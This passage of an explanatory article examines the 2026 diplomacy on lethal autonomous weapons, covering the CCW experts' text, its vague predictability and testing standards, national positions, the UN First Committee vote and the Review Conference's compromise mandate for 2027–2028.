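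That compromise left room for different interpretations. Before adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that the text creates no new legal standards and does not require constant, direct human control. It also understood that a system may act autonomously within parameters a person has already authorised, including for self-protection. Under that interpretation, a ship's gun could keep firing at incoming drones without a person approving each shot. A government that expects a person to judge each engagement would reject this interpretation but could still accept the text.

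### Predictability without a measure

Several clauses depend on people knowing in advance what a weapon will do. Under the December draft, states should ensure that those responsible can "adequately" anticipate its effects. A June 2026 draft, as Sari quotes it, required the critical functions to be adequately "predictable, reliable, traceable, and explainable". On 3 September the Chair said that some delegations disputed terms in the paragraph on understanding these systems, and that he had added a clarification. He later summarised the adopted text as requiring that the use and anticipated effects of such weapons "can be understood". None of this wording specifies a test, an error rate or a level of confidence.

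A weapon can be predictable and still dangerous. A gun that fires at every aircraft without a transponder is predictable, but it will hit friendly drones that lack one. A learned policy may be less dangerous but harder to predict. Testers can estimate its average damage over 500 simulated attacks but may be unable to tell which drone it will engage next. A useful standard would need to state whether it covers the average result, the worst plausible result or each decision.

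Testing a system "adequately" can also take thousands of flights. If testers fly 100 friendly drones past a battery and it fires at none, the true rate of wrongful engagements could still be as high as about 3 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 flights without a mistake, and the result would apply only to similar drones, sensors and surroundings.

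The December draft recommends tests and realistic simulations of weapons in the environments where forces will use them. It does not require simulations to include friendly aircraft, missed detections or an operator. A government could regard Palmas's simulation as realistic because its sensors are noisy, even though it has no aircraft that the guns should spare. The draft also recommends measures against automation bias but does not suggest how to measure whether they work.

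The December draft recommends a new legal review when a modification has a "significant impact" on how the weapon identifies, selects or engages targets, or on its expected effects. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, wanted to delete "significant" because it might permit too much. A small software update to a classifier could affect how it recognises only one rare type of drone, and the significance of that impact would be hard to judge without testing the update on that type.

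### Why some states consider existing law sufficient

The best argument against new rules starts from the fact that humanitarian law already covers every weapon, including those not yet invented. The law binds people, so a crew that fires recklessly breaks it whether it uses an old gun or an automatic one. In *Agenda item 5(b)* (2020), the American delegation argued that a machine is not a moral agent that comes between people and their decisions, so people who use autonomous functions remain responsible. Describing the machine as the decision-maker could wrongly suggest otherwise.

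New restrictions could also lead to more deaths. Russia told a preparatory meeting on 8 September 2026 that autonomous weapons can considerably reduce the harmful effects of force, and that each state should decide how to exercise human control. The delegate gave no figures, but the claim about reducing harm is most plausible for air defence. In the 50-drone example, requiring one operator to approve every shot would leave about 42 hostile drones unengaged. If they were heading for a power station or a hospital, the requirement would protect a friendly drone but endanger many civilians.

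Sari supports work on a common text but warns that definitions of the human role based on today's division of labour between people and machines will soon be out of date. He would rather leave the role undefined than define it poorly.

The experts' text does not require approval for each target everywhere, though these arguments are persuasive against a treaty that would. Limits on area and duration would still allow fast defensive fire. Existing law also lets each state decide how reliable a classifier must be and how long an authorisation may last. Austria warned at the same meeting, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that many differing national interpretations could undermine the law.

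In March, the ICRC said that the text should clarify how existing rules apply to autonomous weapons and add specific measures, not just restate the law. Pakistan similarly argued that safeguards should be judged by whether they meet current challenges, not by whether their wording already appears in humanitarian law. Neither argument shows that a treaty would prevent mistakes. The five wrongful shoot-downs that Bode and Watts studied involved bad labels, broken communications and poor training, and a treaty would help only if states fixed those problems.

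### The October vote and the November compromise

In October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution on autonomous weapons. According to Anews, the ICRC described it as a call by 163 of the UN's 193 member states to negotiate an instrument. Such a resolution puts political pressure on governments, but it does not oblige them to sign a treaty and cannot override the consensus rule in the Geneva talks.

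The CCW's Seventh Review Conference took place the following month. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to a Reuters report relayed by Khaama Press. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that in September the Geneva philanthropic group Lex International had also named India as a key opponent of negotiations.

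Supporters wanted to use the September text as a basis for negotiations while governments still agreed on it. Austria argued that another round of discussion would not resolve the remaining disputes. Bangladesh had told the experts in August that states limit weapons when doing so serves their security, and that if they waited, technology could overtake the agreement already reached. Russia wanted the expert group to remain a forum for discussion. China and Britain were less definite before the conference, and both supported a new mandate that everyone could accept.

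The compromise gives the expert group a mandate for 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures. In 2028 the group is to recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement", though Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding instrument by the end of 2026. According to Anews, Stop Killer Robots criticised the exclusion of civil society and observers from many of the discussions.

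The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty immediately. It wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A battery that fires only at drones would be restricted if its users could predict its effects sufficiently, and banned if they could not. Like the experts' text, the ICRC's position depends on how predictable a weapon's effects must be. The ban on targeting people would not cover an attack on an airliner that the battery misidentified as a drone, because the battery would have been aiming at an object. The restrictions on area, duration and situations of use would have to prevent such an attack.

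Supporters of a treaty can pursue negotiations without consensus. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) describes a procedure under Article 8 of the convention that allows 65 parties, currently a majority, to convene a negotiating conference. By August, 66 parties had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, although some might not want to proceed without the major military powers. A protocol negotiated this way would bind only the states that joined it, so if the United States, Russia and Israel stayed out, it would not apply to the Patriot, Tor or Iron Dome batteries their own forces operate.
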